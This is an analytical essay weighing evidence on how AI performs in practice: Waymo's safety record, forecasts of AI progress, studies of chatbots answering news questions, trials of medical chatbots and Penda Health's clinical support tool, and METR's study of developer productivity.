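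Because Waymo operates in only some cities, a better comparison is possible. A pollster could survey residents before and after Waymo arrives, whether or not they ride, and ask the same questions in a similar city without the service. If confidence rose only where the taxis had arrived, the enthusiasm of early riders could not explain it. Some doubt about the cause would remain, because Waymo may choose cities that already welcome it, and residents may gain confidence from seeing the cars every day without ever riding in one.

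How much confidence the cars deserve depends on where they drive. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This is a strong result, given the distance covered. In November the cars were giving more than half a million rides a week.

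On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept serving city streets. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one without a fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

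The freeway incidents are consistent with the 82% figure. They happened after the period it covers and, according to Waymo, caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have counted as injury crashes. They show that a car can behave badly in ways that a count of injuries misses. The figure is also an average over the places and roads where Waymo chose to drive, so it cannot show how safe the cars are on freeways alone, in a city with different weather or streets, or after a software change. It does not apply to other companies' cars. The evidence supports the claim that Waymo's cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the roads they served up to June 2026, but not the much broader claim that self-driving cars are safer than people.

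### Experts also underestimated progress

AI researchers and professional forecasters can use the best public models, so poor access cannot explain their mistakes. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. What they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

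| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a person needs | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
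| Combined yearly rate of revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Solving a famous open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher, asked in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The most striking error is in the last row, where the median forecast in a survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences was off by about 28 years. Todd, who follows AI closely, gave the same event only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between difficult problems with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea.

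Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so the equivalent rise from 10% is to 20%, but someone who expects another two points will predict only 12%. A subscription to the best model would not have corrected either mistake, so poor access cannot be the only cause of underestimation.

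Access to new models may still have affected the results. Accuracy was roughly highest among company leaders, who see new models first, followed by researchers, who know the field well, and then the public, most of whom see neither the models nor the research. But superforecasters, who could have bought any public product, did about as badly as the public. Company leaders also have commercial reasons to predict rapid progress, and when progress is rapid, the most optimistic group will look well informed whatever its reasons. Todd's scoring covers one such period, and the same leaders might have come last in a slower one.

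Most of the forecasts in the table concern benchmarks and mathematics, where the best system sets the record under favourable settings. The cautious forecasters did well on wider effects. Most of them, including Todd, had expected no large change in economic output or employment by now, and Todd finds none. The one forecast on which he thinks he may have been too optimistic was that the leading AI companies would be earning $225 billion a year by the end of 2026.

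## News questions: two studies of chatbots that seem to disagree

Anyone can check a forecast about a benchmark against the score a model later reaches, but there is no agreed score for how well AI answers questions about the news. Two careful studies of this produced figures that look incompatible. In 2025, journalists found a significant problem in 45% of chatbots' answers. In 2026, researchers found that four of the six models they tested answered more than 90% of the questions correctly.

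More and more people get news from chatbots. The Reuters Institute's international survey found that 10% of respondents used them for news in 2026, up three points from a year earlier, as did 16% of those under 35 (Advanced Television, *Trust in news hits record low*, 2026). A survey by Ofcom, the British media regulator, found that one in five Britons use AI to access news (Ponsford, *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*, 2026).

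### What the broadcasters tested

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes a study that the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC and 21 other broadcasters, in 18 countries and 14 languages. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, they put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and the search chatbot Perplexity. The questions came from people's searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?"

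Journalists then rated 2,709 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. They assessed each answer's accuracy, sourcing and context, whether it separated opinion from fact, and whether it wrongly attributed opinions to a broadcaster. An inaccuracy was "significant" if it could materially mislead a reader. Of the answers, 45% had at least one significant issue of some kind, and 81% had at least a minor one.

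| Share of answers with a significant issue | Of any kind | With sourcing | With factual accuracy, leaving quotations aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 17% |

Gemini did worst overall but made the fewest serious factual errors, as the last column shows. I calculated that column from the counts in the report's appendix. With misquotations included, the four chatbots were about equal, at 18% to 22%. Gemini's trouble was with sources. It linked to no specific page in 42% of its answers, and in 54% it made claims such as "according to Radio France" that readers could not verify.

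The EBU suspects the test may have prompted this. Every question began with a request to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, and Gemini may have named the broadcaster without finding anything it had published. Hardly anyone asks about the news like that, so Gemini's 76% may be too high for ordinary use. It also raises the average, since the other three chatbots together had significant issues in about 34% of answers.

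Some of the factual errors were serious by any standard. In late May, ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot each gave at least one broadcaster an answer saying that Francis was still Pope. He had died in April, a fact included in the same Copilot answer.

### The case for testing free versions

The broadcasters tested free versions of the chatbots because these were the default and probably the most common way to use them, and because, in their view, people should have access to accurate news whether or not they pay. They also kept the default settings and avoided elaborate prompts, because they had little evidence that ordinary people use such prompts.

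The first reason is sound for ChatGPT, since more than nine in ten of its users did not pay. But the opening request was not the only way the test differed from ordinary use. Many broadcasters normally try to block AI companies from their websites but lifted those blocks for the test, which should have made good answers easier to find. The test also left out the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results, because Google often showed none for current news. Many people may get AI answers from those summaries more often than from any chatbot.

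The broadcasters also had a stake in the result. They want more control over how AI companies use their work, and their journalists were judging, among other things, how chatbots had represented their own employers. Hiding the chatbots' names kept the journalists from favouring one company over another, but it could not remove any bias they had about chatbots in general.

### Whether the chatbots had improved

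*Representation of BBC News content in AI Assistants* (Elliott, 2025) describes a smaller study that the BBC ran alone in December 2024, in which 51% of answers had significant issues. Gemini was again the worst, at over 60%, according to *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies* (Tobitt, 2025). The later figure of 45% is not directly comparable because it covers 22 broadcasters in many languages rather than one in English, so the EBU compared the BBC's own results from both rounds. The share of the BBC's answers with significant issues fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237.

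The two rounds used different versions of the products:

| | December 2024 | May and June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Enterprise, with GPT-4o | Free, with GPT-4o |
| Copilot | Pro | Free |
| Gemini | Standard | Free, with Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Perplexity | Pro | Free |

Three of the four chatbots moved from a paid version to a free one. If paid versions are better at news, the 14-point fall understates how much the chatbots improved, but paid versions may not be better. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o both times, and Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* reports that premium chatbots gave more confidently wrong answers than free ones.

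Another change probably made the second round easier. To coordinate so many broadcasters, the organisers had to settle the questions further in advance, so fewer were about stories that were still changing, which are hard for chatbots. The samples are also small, so even if the answers were a random sample, chance could move the difference by about eight points in either direction. The BBC's chatbot answers probably did get better in those six months, but the 14-point difference is a rough figure, and it is unclear whether the changes in versions and questions together made it too large or too small.

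### From four free chatbots to "AI"

The EBU's report states which products it covers and when, but its publicity was less precise. On its web page for the study, the EBU wrote that "AI routinely misrepresents news content" in every language and on every platform tested. The BBC's announcement, which drwebdomain.blog's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content* (2025) reproduced, added "45% of the time" to its headline. "Misrepresent" is a strong word for some of what that figure includes, because a correct answer with no link to a source also counted as having a significant issue.

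Among the newspapers and trade publications that covered the study, The News stayed close to the BBC's headline with *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*. MLex's *AI chatbots significantly wrong on news almost half the time* (2025) changes "issues" to wrong answers, although the summary under the headline correctly gives 20% for significant problems with accuracy. MediaPost's *AI Assistants Provide Answers Full Of Errors, Study Says* gives no number. Someone who saw only these headlines could reasonably conclude that AI gets the news wrong about half the time. But the broadcasters had found that four free products, in early summer 2025, made serious errors of fact or quotation in a fifth of their answers.

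The 45% figure was also still being cited after the products had changed. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) included it in coverage of the EBU's campaign for regulation. The article dates the report to October 2025, but the answers were 13 months old by the time the article appeared, and OpenAI had changed ChatGPT's free default model several times since GPT-4o.

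Academics can mix up the numbers too. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls the international study a close precursor and gives its result as 51%. But 51% was the BBC's figure from December 2024, when three of the four products were paid versions.

### Same-day questions in February 2026

Suzgun and colleagues tested whether chatbots could find facts that journalists had published only hours before. Each day from 9 to 22 February 2026, they collected the top stories from six BBC services: English for the US and Canada, French for Africa, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller and cheaper Google model, turned each service's stories for the day into 25 multiple-choice questions with five options. One question was why NASA had cut short a launch rehearsal for its Artemis II mission; the answer was a hydrogen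 leak. Six models then answered all 2,100 questions with web search switched on.

| Model | All six services | US and Canada | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 96.6% | 90.0% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 96.9% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 96.0% | 88.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 95.7% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 88.6% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 74.3% | 54.6% |

These are strong results for such fresh news, but they depended on web search. When the researchers switched it off for the US and Canadian questions, accuracy fell by 31 to 46 points.

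The cheaper Gemini 3 Flash beat the larger Gemini 3 Pro by 1.9 points, so paying for the larger model brought no benefit on this task. Flash may have had a small advantage because it had written the questions, though the researchers' checks suggest this was worth about one point at most. In about 21% of its errors, Pro followed its own reasoning over the evidence it had found, compared with 6% to 10% for the other models. Such errors made up roughly 28 of Pro's 2,100 answers and five to nine of Flash's, a difference large enough to explain about half the gap between them.

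### Why the models did worse in Hindi

Every model scored lowest in Hindi, where the average was 79%, compared with 89% to 91% for the other five services. French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish were within about two and a half points of English, so the models did not do badly in every language other than English. They also wrote fluent Hindi and could reason in it.

According to Suzgun and colleagues, the chatbots mostly failed at the search stage. In such a failure, a model is asked in Hindi about a detail in a Hindi story, but its search tool returns an English page on the same subject that gives a different detail. The model then accurately repeats the English page. In one case, a BBC Hindi article gave Indians' share of the world's merchant sailors as 7%, but the model answered from English shipping sites, which gave 10% to 12%.

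Across all languages, about 39% of errors occurred because the chatbot found nothing useful, and 33% because it found a related source with different details. These shares are approximate, because three AI models sorted the errors and all three agreed on only 55% of them. The Hindi errors are better evidence. Models from four companies often made the same wrong substitutions, which suggests a shared weakness in search. English Wikipedia was the most cited site for Hindi questions, but it made up only 3.1% of citations, which is weak evidence that models rely on English sources for Indian news.

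Two features of the test probably widened the gap. BBC Hindi carries more local, transport and education stories, and the models did worse on these in every language. When the researchers compared stories on the same topic, the Hindi gap shrank but did not disappear. They also sent all their questions from servers in the United States, where a search engine may favour English pages. Someone asking from Delhi might get better answers, but the researchers did not test the effect of location.

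Some of these errors are also debatable. A model that gives the sailors' share as 10% is repeating a published figure, and is wrong only in that the BBC article gave a different one. The same thing happened in English. When asked for the average audience of the television series *Dawson's Creek*, Grok 4 calculated 4.95 million from the figures for each season and chose "five million". This counted as wrong because the BBC had written "about six million".

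### Open questions and false premises

People who ask a chatbot about the news don't usually supply five possible answers. To see how much the options helped, the researchers asked one day's questions in April 2026 both ways. Average accuracy was 87% with options and 70% to 71% without. The drop ranged from about 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro to about 22 for GPT-4o mini, and the models ranked in the same order either way.

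One of GPT-5's correct answers from February shows how options can help. The question was about the rate of gun licences in British Columbia. GPT-5 could not find the published rate, so it used an old population figure to estimate about 6,050 per 100,000 people. It then picked the nearest option, 6,240, which was right. Without the options, it would presumably have given its own estimate.

The models did far worse when a question contained a mistake. For four days, Suzgun and colleagues altered a detail in some of the US and Canadian questions and added a sixth option to them, for insufficient information. One altered question asked what share of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government, the White House had started or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The BBC article gave a figure of 53% but credited it to the Center for Progressive Reform. A model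 that matched the number to the topic without accounting for the changed source chose 53% and was wrong.

Four models answered 100 such questions each. They had scored 88% to 96% on ordinary questions, but on these Grok 4 scored 70%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 46% and GPT-5 19%, barely above the 17% expected from guessing. GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64% of the time. Claude detected it in 78% of cases, more often than Grok did, but often failed to choose the right answer. Claude's warning might still have helped a user more than a correct answer that didn't mention the mistake.

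People do misremember the news, so the weakness is real. But a program wrote these questions to mislead, and only in English, and nobody has measured how often real users make such mistakes. The 19% is therefore weak evidence of how often GPT-5 would mislead someone in a normal week. The researchers treat the result as suggestive.

### Whether the researchers tested what people use

Suzgun and colleagues say in their introduction that they set out to test the web products that hundreds of millions of people use. According to their methods section, however, they reached the models through the companies' programming interfaces, which developers use to build their own software. They used a fixed prompt and settings that reduced random variation. They also used each company's own search tool, which brings the test closer to the real products, but they don't report checking whether the consumer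 apps would have given the same answers.

The study's results probably differ from what people get in the apps, because companies add their own hidden instructions to them. Web search was also always on in the study's main test, but Anthropic's published instructions for Claude tell it to suggest that users turn on search when they want recent information, so some people may ask about today's news with it off.

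The difference matters most for ChatGPT. The researchers conclude from GPT-5's 85% that the most widely used chatbot was also the least accurate of the leading ones. But they tested a model released in August 2025, and free users of ChatGPT had been getting GPT-5.2 Instant by default since December. That newer model may have been better or worse at news, so neither the 85% nor the 19% on false premises can be assumed to apply to it.

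### Why 45% and 90% cannot be compared

| | EBU | Suzgun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the answers | May and June 2025 | February 2026 |
| Systems | Free versions of four chatbots | Six models, through programming interfaces |
| Questions | 30 common searches, chosen well in advance | 2,100 questions about details in that day's stories |
| Form of the answer | Open | A choice of five options |
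| Scoring | Journalists looked for problems of several kinds | Software checked the choice against a BBC article |
| Headline figure | Answers with any significant issue | Correct choices |

Comparing figures from the two studies doesn't measure chatbots' progress, because the questions and the scoring changed along with the models. Subtracting the earlier study's 45% from 100% leaves 55%, which is 35 points below the 90% reported less than a year later. But other figures from the same studies give the opposite result. In 2025, 80% of answers had no significant inaccuracy, while in 2026 models got about 71% of open questions right, a drop of about nine points.

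If a chatbot gave the right date for an event without linking to a source, Suzgun and colleagues' software would count the answer as correct, but the broadcasters' journalists would record a significant issue. Multiple-choice questions also cannot detect a misleading summary made up of true statements. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that got facts right but failed on context and judgement, even lending credibility to conspiracy theories.

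The broadcasters' evidence supports a claim about typical use in May and June 2025, when journalists found a significant issue, most often with sourcing, in 45% of the answers that four free chatbots gave to common news questions. Even that claim is a little uncertain because of how the questions were worded. Suzgun and colleagues' evidence supports something closer to a best-case claim. In February 2026, four of six models with web search picked the right detail from that day's BBC stories more than 90% of the time when the question was accurate and the answer was among the options. Both claims can be true, and neither study measured what readers came to believe.

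A repeat of the broadcasters' study, with the same scoring and the current free versions, would show whether typical answers have improved. In a press release, the EBU (2025) said that it and its members were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no repeat appears to have come out in 2026. The best figure for how free chatbots handle the news therefore describes products that their makers have since replaced. A repeat would be slow work, since the first international round needed 271 journalists, and the journalists said that checking one answer could take several hours.

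## Medical advice: a capable model and users who do no better

Unlike the two news studies, a British trial of medical advice measured both chatbots' answers and what people took from them. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked people to work out what might be wrong with a patient and how urgently the patient needed care. Three language models tested alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, less often than people without a chatbot.

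### The British trial

The Oxford-led team recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Three doctors had written ten scenarios about illnesses such as gallstones, pneumonia and the common cold, revising each one until they agreed on the right level of care. Four other doctors then listed the conditions worth considering in each scenario. The scenarios included irrelevant details of the patient's life and medical history, so participants had to decide what mattered.

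The researchers randomly gave each participant GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or no model. They chose GPT-4o as the model the public was most likely to use. Llama 3 is a Meta model that anyone can download, and Command R+, from Cohere, searches the web before it answers. People in the control group, who were given no model, could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most meant a search engine or a trusted site such as the one run by the NHS, Britain's public health service. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions behind their choice. Their list counted as correct if any condition on it matched the doctors' list. Each of the four groups contributed 600 answers.

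| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User names one in the final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User chooses the right level of care | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

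The paper's abstract says that chatbot users did "no better than the control group". They did worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, and Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that the control group succeeded more than 40% of the time. The groups did about equally well at choosing the level of care, with around 43% of answers right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

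People don't usually do worse with AI than without it. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* summarises a review of 106 experiments in medicine and other fields, which found that people with AI outperformed people alone in 85% of studies. But Bean and colleagues' control group could consult the whole web, so this was a demanding comparison for the chatbots. The trial shows that the chatbots were no improvement on people's usual sources, but not that they were worse than no help at all.

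### Where the models' ability was lost

On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, 26 points below what they scored when tested alone. The success rate fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the user's final answer, a larger drop than the first.

The earlier loss began when users left out information. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that in 16, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes a participant who asked about severe stomach pains but didn't say where the pain was or how often it came. The model suggested indigestion. With the missing details, it would probably have suggested gallstones, the correct answer.

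The Star attributed about half of the mistakes to "user error", which is a little unfair to them. People without medical training can't be expected to know which details matter, which is why doctors ask questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the doctor's diagnosis from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis. A chatbot that answers before asking any questions skips much of the work of taking a history.

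The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model recommended Australia's emergency number, although all the participants lived in Britain.

Users then had to choose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of these were on the doctors' list. Users' final answers contained 1.33 conditions on average, and 38.7% of these were on the list, only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. According to Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, participants did not always notice or remember the right diagnosis when they wrote their answer.

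People may also find it hard to tell a good medical answer from a weaker one. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The physicians' ratings differed clearly between the chatbots, while the laypeople rated all three favourably. Ten people are too few to prove much, but the result is consistent with the British trial.

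Part of the gap may come from the scoring. One match was enough, so longer lists had a better chance, and the models may have listed more conditions when tested alone than users did. The participants were also paid £2.25 to act out an illness. Someone with real stomach pain can answer questions that a written scenario doesn't cover, but may also be too frightened to read a long reply carefully.

The Science News headline about questions that "stump AI chatbots" attributes to the models a failure that mostly arose in their interactions with users. The Star's "frequently wrong" has more support, because about two-thirds of the conditions that came up in conversation were not on the doctors' list. But the same models almost always named a relevant condition when they had all the facts. The trial supports the claim that in 2024, British adults who used these models on invented cases made no better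 decisions than adults who used their usual sources.

### Why simulated patients did not predict the result

Testing a medical chatbot with another language model playing the patient is much cheaper than recruiting 1,298 people. To see whether this works, Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing every participant. They gave it the scenario, told it that it had no medical knowledge and asked it to write short messages in plain language. It then consulted each of the three models.

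The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, both much more often than the real participants did. They also behaved too uniformly. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did.

A test whose scores are too high can still be useful if it shows which cases people will find difficult, but the test with simulated patients hardly did. In cases where simulated patients scored ten points higher at choosing the level of care, real GPT-4o users scored only about three points higher. For naming conditions, the simulated and real scores were unrelated.

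The likely reason is that a simulated patient can refer to the whole scenario and does not behave like a person. One participant held back a symptom to test the chatbot. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could answer. GPT-4o also keeps its medical knowledge when told to act as if it had none, which may help it recognise the right suggestion.

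The models' scores on exam questions were also a poor guide to how well their users would do. The researchers gave the models 236 medical licensing exam questions about the same medical conditions. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on a topic while its users scored under 20% on the matching scenario.

### Whether newer models close the gap

*Nature Medicine* published the trial in February 2026, 16 months after the last participant had finished, a common delay in academic research. By then, ChatGPT's free users had GPT-5.2 Instant. Critics can fairly object that the trial tested models most people no longer use. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would probably do better on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether users would benefit.

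More medical knowledge could not have helped much with naming conditions, because the models alone already scored 95%. To close the gap, a newer model would have to ask about missing symptoms and make its main conclusion hard to overlook. Newer models may do both, but a higher exam score is not evidence that they do. Choosing the level of care left more room for improvement, since the models alone were right only 56% of the time.

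Most of the 2026 research on newer models leaves out the users. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) tests Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which free users of Claude and ChatGPT had at the time, with another language model playing the patient. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that GPT-5.5 gave the best answers of three models to questions about breathing problems, but all three underestimated the urgency of some cases. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* describes a test in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, recommended care within a day or two for more than half of the cases that needed an emergency department. These results suggest that judging urgency is still a weakness, but they cannot show what a patient would have done with the advice.

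A Google chatbot took medical histories from 98 patients at one hospital's clinic while physicians watched, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). The physicians never had to stop a conversation for any of the safety reasons set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six. The result is encouraging because taking a history means asking for the details that the British participants left out. But the study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the chatbot left patients better off, and Google's parent company paid for it.

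A closer equivalent of the British trial took place in China, where researchers randomly assigned laypeople to use either the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek or a search engine. Veeva's trial listing marks it as completed, but no results appear to be public. There is not yet good evidence on whether newer models have closed the gap for the public.

### A model that checks clinicians' work

GPT-4o produced better results at Penda Health, a chain of affordable clinics in Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a year of supervised practice. Whenever the clinician finishes a section of the notes, such as the symptoms or the diagnosis, Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the notes to GPT-4o with Kenyan treatment guidelines and information about the clinics. A green tick means that the model found no problem, and a yellow bell offers advice that the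 clinician can open or ignore. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but still makes the decision.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly given the tool to about half its clinicians. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had it, looked for errors in the notes from 5,666 visits.

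| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction in the main period, with active rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 17% | 32% |
| Choosing tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

These are relative reductions. In the main period, the tool prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. The figures imply that the physicians still found treatment errors in about 49% of visits, down from about 57%.

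The physicians who judged the visits saw only the notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones. Some of the improvement, especially in history-taking, may therefore reflect better record-keeping. Two physicians judging the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. The median visit was also longer with the tool, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

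### The part played by active rollout

In the first month, Penda trained its clinicians to use AI Consult but gave them little further support. These clinicians ended 35–40% of visits with a red alert unresolved. The rate was about the same for clinicians without the tool, whose alerts the software recorded but did not display. Clinicians with AI Consult evidently either did not see many of its warnings or did not act on them.

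Penda then appointed enthusiastic clinicians to coach their colleagues and showed each user how they ranked on unresolved alerts. The share of visits with an unresolved alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. The reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors also grew, as the table shows.

Korom and colleagues credit much of this to the active rollout, but coaching was not the only change. During the first month, Penda's engineers also made the tool faster and adjusted its instructions, and clinicians had time to get used to it. The evidence supports a combined effect of coaching, practice and better software, although the statistical ranges for the two periods overlap. Software design also seems to have affected the use of an earlier version of AI Consult, in which clinicians had to click a button to get advice and did so in only about 60% of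 visits.

During the first month, AI Consult produced several red alerts recommending oxygen for an infant with fever, vomiting and low oxygen levels. The infant later died. It is unclear whether the clinician saw the alerts, because the software did not yet display red alerts reliably.

### Whether patients recovered better

Fewer errors in the notes did not lead to a measurable improvement in patients' health. Eight days after their visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance, and Penda reached fewer than four in ten patients for this follow-up.

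A trial designed mainly to measure patients' health began four days after the first study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, followed 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. Their main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering from a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed in 2.2% of cases with the tool and 2.0% without. Patients were unevenly spread across clinics and clinicians, and once the analysis adjusted for this, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial does not establish a benefit.

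The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. They could easily have missed a smaller benefit, since 98% of patients avoided treatment failure without AI. Some clinicians in the control group may also have used AI Consult in the earlier study and learned from it, which would have narrowed the difference between the groups.

Expert reviewers did find better care in the notes of clinicians who had the tool. Those clinicians had 1.74 times the odds of a better rating for their diagnosis and 1.71 times the odds for their treatment plan. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) reports that result in its headline, though a headline saying that AI had not improved patients' health would have been just as accurate.

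Much of the tool's advice again had little effect. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated about 92% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The researchers added no incentives to use the tool, unlike in the earlier study.

Individual patients can benefit in ways that barely show up in such averages. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who heard the sign of a heart defect in an infant and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed the defect. She credited AI Consult and said that without it the child "would have just gone home".

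### What product design and training can explain

The British trial and AI Consult both used GPT-4o, so the age of the model cannot explain why their results differed. Almost everything else about the two products was different.

| | British trial | AI Consult, first study |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Members of the public | Trained clinicians |
| What the model received | Whatever the user typed | The clinician's notes and local guidelines |
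| When it gave advice | When the user asked | Automatically, at each stage of the visit |
| Form of the advice | A conversation | A colour, a reason and a suggested action |
| Help with using it | Instructions for the task | Training, coaching and feedback |
| Comparison group | People with their usual sources | Clinicians without the tool |
| Main result | Fewer relevant conditions named | 16% fewer diagnostic errors |

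AI Consult reduced both of the losses seen in the British trial, because a clinician had already examined the patient and written down the findings, and a red alert was hard to overlook. But we can't measure the effect of design by comparing the two, because clinicians know much more medicine than the public. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model got 77.5% of their leading diagnoses right, compared with 32.4% for those without. People with some medical training seem able to use a model's suggestions in a way that the British participants could not. The changes within Penda are better evidence for the effect of design and coaching, since the clinicians and the model stayed largely the same while use of the tool rose.

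Nobody coaches a person who asks a chatbot about a headache at home, so the chatbot has to make up for what that person doesn't know. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) describes Wayfinding AI, a chatbot designed to ask about the user's situation before giving a full answer. Its developers compared it with an ordinary chatbot in a randomised study of 130 people, looking at which one users preferred and how the conversations differed. They did not test whether users made better health decisions.

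## Programmers: a finding about early-2025 tools that outlived them

Programming is one of the subjects in which language models have improved most, but in the best-known experiment on programmers, AI slowed them down. METR, a non-profit that studies what AI systems can do, ran the experiment between February and June 2025. People were still citing the result in the summer of 2026, although METR had written in February of that year that AI was probably speeding developers up by then.

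### The trial of early 2025

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 open-source developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, and had strict quality standards. METR paid the developers $150 an hour to do real work on them, such as fixing bugs and adding features.

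Each developer listed tasks in advance and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw with even odds then allowed AI on 136 tasks and ruled out generative AI on the other 110. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tools they liked, or none, but they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of the time.

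Earlier studies often counted lines of code or submitted changes, which can rise without any more work getting done. METR avoided this by measuring how long each task took and having developers define the tasks before the coin toss.

| | Time per task with AI, compared with working without it |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 39% shorter |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 38% shorter |
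| Forecast by the developers | 24% shorter |
| Developers' own estimate afterwards | 20% shorter |
| Measured result | 19% longer |

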